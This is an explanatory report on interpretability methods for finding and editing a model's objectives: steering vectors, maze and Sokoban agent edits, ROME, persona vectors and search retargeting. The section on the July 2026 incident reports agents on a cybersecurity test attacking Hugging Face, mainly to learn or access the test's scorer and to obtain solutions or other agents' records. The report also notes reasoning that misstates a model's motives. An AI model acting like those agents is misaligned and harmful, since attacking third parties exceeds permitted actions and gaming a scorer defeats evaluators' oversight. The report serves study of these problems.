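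Developers already use interpretability tools on questions whose correct answers are unknown. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the reports Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 describe using these tools on questions such as whether, without saying so, a model suspects that it is being tested or thinks about how its work will be graded. Most of the examples include caveats about how far to trust the tools. These caveats are appropriate because success in auditing games is weak evidence that a tool works on such questions.

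### A motive for the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let investigators from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems, study the agents' records. Nobody had planted a motive in the agents, so the investigators had to infer one.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They rely largely on the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. They had AI systems label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. The primary motive was learning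 about the scorer or gaining access to it for around 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent.

The investigators say these figures are uncertain. They had no time to check the labels carefully, and the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Some of those agents were copies of the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that the labelling model had misled them.

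Written reasoning is good evidence of a motive, especially when many agents give the same reason and act on it, but it is not conclusive. Karvonen and colleagues also found cases in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect what drove its answer. Wanting to understand the scorer is also only a means to some further goal. An agent might want to get a high score, do what it thinks the user wants, or help the other agents, and each would imply a different learned objective. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

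A developer can stop the agents without settling any of this, but would need to settle it before choosing a lasting remedy. The developer could give some new copies of the agents a full description of the scorer and others the solutions, then see whether either group still joined an attack. If the description stopped them and the solutions did not, that would be much better evidence for the motive than anything the agents wrote. The investigators couldn't run such experiments on the model behind most of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

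## Changing an objective by editing a model

A developer who finds an unwanted objective in a model can train the model further or try to change the objective by editing the network directly. A goal can't change unless its realiser does, so every edit changes some activations or parameters in the hope that the goal will change with them. If the model then behaves differently, its goal may have changed, or the edit may have caused the model to misrepresent its surroundings or forced certain actions without changing the goal.

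### Three ways to edit a network

One method is to overwrite activations, either with those from another run, as in an interchange intervention, or with numbers that the researchers choose.

Another method, usually called steering, adds a direction to the activations. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer. Researchers often find it by running the network on two inputs that differ in one respect and subtracting:

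$$a'=a+\alpha\,(a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}})$$

Here α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose three activations are (4, 1, 0) when the cheese is in view and (1, 1, 2) when it isn't. The direction is then (3, 0, −2). Subtracting it from activations of (5, 2, 1) gives (2, 2, 3).

Researchers can also alter the parameters, either by further training or by calculating a change to one matrix. If a layer multiplies its input *k* by a matrix *W*, and the researchers want the output to be *v* for that input, they can use

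$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

This gives *W′k* = *v*. The edit doesn't change the output for inputs at right angles to *k*, but as a side effect it partly changes the output for inputs that resemble *k*.

An edit to a model's parameters lasts, whereas researchers have to repeat an edit to its activations on every run. The difference isn't fundamental, though. Mini and colleagues note that adding a fixed direction to the activations at some layer amounts to giving that layer a new bias, which is a parameter that the layer adds on every run.

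### Moving the cheese inside the maze agent

In the 5×5 agent that Mini and colleagues studied, eleven grids of activations track the cheese, and each grid is a 16×16 map of the maze. In one of them, channel 55, the positive values appear where the cheese is.

They first replaced the eleven grids with those from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The grids therefore seem to affect the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

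As a control, the researchers did the same with eleven grids chosen at random, and measured the average change in the probabilities of the agent's moves over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Grids replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking grids | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random grids | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking grids had more effect when the cheese had moved. Mini and colleagues admit that the gap is smaller than one would expect if those grids carried only the cheese's position.

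They then edited the map by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. Sometimes the agent did not go to the edited location, just as it sometimes does not go to real cheese.

To measure this control, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at every open square in turn, and calculated the probability of each move on the direct path there. The geometric mean probability per move averaged 0.647 in 13×13 mazes when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven grids. Because these figures are per move, the chance of walking a ten-step path straight to the target is only 1.3 per cent at 0.647 and 2.6 per cent at 0.695, though the agent could also arrive after a pause or a detour. The averages also include squares near the route to the top right corner, where the unedited agent tends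 to go anyway. The edits worked less well the further a square lay from that route.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of these edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven grids. This redundancy limits control, because the unedited mechanisms still respond to what is in the picture.

### A new goal or a false belief

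After an activation in channel 55 is set, the agent may still be seeking cheese but have the wrong information about where it is. Similarly, holding a magnet next to a ship's compass can make the autopilot steer somewhere else without changing the destination entered in it.

Another of Mini and colleagues' edits supports this reading. They ran the network on a maze with and without its cheese and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese at the fork. In several mazes, the edited agent moved as it did when the researchers removed the cheese, although in a few it did not. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. An agent that no longer wanted cheese would ignore it anywhere, so the edited agent behaved more like one that could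 not see cheese in a particular place.

They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a copy in which a path reached further into the top right. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, and they suggest that it makes the agent give higher priority to going there. That would be closer to changing a goal. But the vector might just signal that the corner is open, since the two mazes differed only in whether a path led to the extreme corner.

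### Tests for a changed goal

Four tests would help to distinguish changing a goal from forcing a behaviour:

- **New means.** If something blocks the usual way to the new target, the system finds another way.
- **New settings.** The change carries over to situations that the researchers didn't use to design the edit.
- **Intact beliefs and skills.** The system still represents its surroundings correctly and is as competent as before.
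- **Failure of random edits.** Edits of the same size in random directions don't have the same effect.

An edit that only made "up" and "right" more likely at every step would fail the test of new means whenever the route to the corner starts by going left. An edit that gave the agent a false belief about where the cheese is can pass, because the agent will also take a detour to get there. Letting the agent arrive and then stopping the edit helps distinguish a false belief from a changed objective. An agent that wants cheese should move on when it finds none, while one that wants to be in that place should stay.

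Random edits are a necessary comparison because a large disturbance can change behaviour in many ways, some of which will resemble the intended change by chance.

### Changing plans in the Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues edited the plans that their probes had found in a Sokoban agent. A probe has a list of 32 numbers for each label it can assign to a square, such as "the agent will step here from the left" or "never". Adding a label's list to the square's activations pushes the agent towards representing that label.

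The team built levels with a short path and a long path to the boxes. Left alone, the agent took the short one. At every step, the researchers added the list for "never" to the squares on the short path. They also added the list for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path, until the agent stepped on it. In other levels, they did the same with two routes for pushing a box. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer way. They compared the results with those of random lists of similar size, in 200 levels of each type:

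| Layer edited | Agent takes long path | With random lists | Box takes long route | With random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random lists did better than one might expect, and their success varied widely. This may be because a strong enough disturbance on the short path sometimes deters the agent, whatever the disturbance's direction. The success rate fell when the edit was too strong, which Bush and colleagues attribute to activations outside the network's normal range.

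These edits change the agent's route but not its goal, since it still pushes every box onto a target. The unedited agent's behavior is better evidence that it has this goal. When the researchers added a wall across its planned route partway through a level, it formed a new route to the target. It also planned routes from boxes to targets in levels that did not contain the agent. When the researchers instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent sometimes failed to switch to it.

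### How the edits do on the tests

| Edit | New means | New settings | Beliefs and skills | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting cheese-tracking activations (Mini and colleagues) | Impossible to test in these mazes | Works in many mazes, but less well far from the route to the corner | Still navigates; probably wrong about where the cheese is | Copying random grids had less effect; no random version of the hand edit |
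| Subtracting the cheese vector (Mini and colleagues) | No new target | Works only if the cheese is in nearly the same place | Often acts as if the cheese were hidden | Not tested |
| Adding plan directions (Bush and colleagues) | Takes a longer way to the same target | Works in purpose-built levels | Still solves the level when the edit succeeds | Succeed in 4 to 34 per cent of cases |

Researchers would need mazes with loops to test whether the maze agent takes a new route to its target when one is blocked. The agent's current mazes have no loops, so there is only one route to each square, and blocking it would put the target out of reach.

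The Sokoban edits do fairly well on the other three tests but leave the goal unchanged, so those tests can show that an edit is precise without showing that it changed a goal. A better experiment would edit the activations that mark the targets, so that the agent treats an ordinary floor square as a target, and then place a wall in front of the box. If the agent pushed the box to that square by another route, the edit would at least have given its planning a new target.

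### Traits in language models

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and their co-authors published a way to find "persona vectors", directions in a language model's activations that correspond to character traits. Another model writes pairs of instructions, one encouraging a trait such as flattery and the other discouraging it. The researchers collect the first model's answers under both kinds of instruction, then subtract the average activations for the discouraging instructions from the average for the encouraging ones. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it.

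Steering against a trait in this way also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. The models lost less ability when the researchers instead added the direction during further training and removed it afterwards. Adding the direction can help prevent the trait because, if the direction already supplies it during training, the parameters need to change less to produce it.

A trait need not be an objective. An objective is what a system is trying to bring about, while a trait can be a way of doing almost anything, as politeness is. Flattery could be either. A model may praise whatever people write out of habit, or it may use praise to win their approval. As with the reward-model biases, changing what the model believes could distinguish the two. If the model's objective were approval, it would become blunt with someone after learning that they dislike praise.

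The same check could show what a steering edit has changed. If adding the flattery direction makes the model praise people who like praise and speak bluntly to people who prefer bluntness, the edit has strengthened something like a desire for approval. If the model instead adds compliments to every answer, the edit has changed its style. Other traits, such as a tendency to make up facts, are even less like goals, because a model can make up facts without trying to achieve anything.

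### What successful and failed edits show

A successful edit shows that some variable inside the network controls the behaviour, but not that this variable is the whole objective. Channel 55 only partly controls where the maze agent goes. The other ten grids, the agent's tendency to head for the corner, and any mechanisms Mini and colleagues didn't find also affect its path.

A failed edit is also weak evidence that a network has no objective. The simplest reason is redundancy. Suppose two activations both record that the cheese is to the left, each with the value 5, and the next layer uses whichever is larger. Setting one of them to 0 changes nothing, because the other is still 5, but setting one to 9 raises the value the next layer uses. Someone who only tried erasing each activation in turn would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

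An edit can also fail because researchers make it in the wrong layer. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter. The agent solved these levels only if they gave it extra time to compute before it moved or made certain edits to its plan. Editing the box's planned direction worked well in layer 3, but in layer 2 it did no better than a random edit. Editing the agent's own planned path worked well in layer 2 and much less well in layer 3.

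The effect of an edit also depends on whether the vector is added or subtracted. Subtracting the cheese vector changed the maze agent's choices but adding it did not, while the reverse was true of the corner vector. If Mini and colleagues had tried only one sign for each, they could have concluded that one of the vectors had nothing to do with the agent's behaviour.

### Where information is and where editing works

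*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found little support for the assumption that one should edit a network where it stores whatever one wants to change. The paper tested this assumption on facts in language models.

Researchers used a method called causal tracing to locate a fact in a model. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researchers added random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", the probability dropped to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few neighbouring layers at a time. Layers carry the information if restoring them brought the probability back up.

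They mainly edited facts with ROME, a more careful version of the matrix edit described above, to make the model give a false answer. They applied it to 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had got right. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers that carried the fact. In layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between how strongly the layer carried a fact and how well the edit worked was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

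ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it explained at most another 3.2 per cent.

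They suggest that information builds up over many layers, and that a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing would then show where the model carries a fact, while editing would show where someone can most easily change its answer. They tested only short factual statements in English, on models far smaller than today's largest, and results about facts may not carry over to goals. But the distinction still applies to goals. The place where a probe can read a model's target may be a poor place to change it, and a successful edit somewhere else is weak evidence that the target is stored there.

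### Redirecting a search

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more ambitious edit in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He assumes that a trained system contains a concept that matches what its developers want it to aim at, such as "what the user intends", and a general-purpose search that can look for ways to reach whatever target it is given. Developers would find both and make the concept the search's target.

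If this worked, it would solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the target its developers chose. Developers would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth admits that they would probably need to compose the target out of the system's own concepts and repeat the edit during training, so that the system never has time to become dangerous with the wrong target. He also thinks the method isn't robust enough for a system much more intelligent than people, in which a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

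The assumption about concepts could be only partly true. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that a system's concepts might correspond to what people care about but be very fuzzy. A search might then find options that fit the system's concept of the user's intent but that no user would want.

The assumption about search is more controversial. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, critics object that efficient searches depend on shortcuts that suit one goal. For example, the route-finding method A* always explores next from the square with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. Suppose the cheese is three steps to the left of a junction, at a dead end, and the corner is three steps to the right. Someone changes the target from the cheese to the corner, but the estimates still measure the distance to the cheese. One step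 to the left then has a total of 1 + 2 = 3, and one step to the right has 1 + 4 = 5, so the search explores the whole left passage before it tries the right. In a small maze this only wastes time, but a system with limited computation might never find the new target.

A commenter gives the example of redirecting Stockfish, a chess program, to keep as many pawns as possible. Its search would still run, but its methods for judging whether a move helps to win would be of little use, and its tables of endgame results would be useless.

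Wentworth replies that a system can work out search shortcuts for new targets. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance between any two points, a useful estimate for any target. He points out that people can take on very different tasks in the same job, which suggests that they have a search that others can redirect. A system that solves problems by dividing them up would also use its search on many smaller problems, so developers should set the target only for the outermost problem and let the system choose its subgoals. One critic accepts that such a system could exist but expects real ones to be more specialised, with search playing a smaller part.

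The game-playing agents fall in between. The Sokoban agent plans in layouts it has never seen, including some with more boxes than it trained on, but its planning starts from boxes and targets and may not work for any other kind of goal. Mini and colleagues could partly redirect the maze agent by changing one activation, but this worked less well for places far from its usual route. Neither agent has been shown to pursue an arbitrary target as competently as the one it learned.
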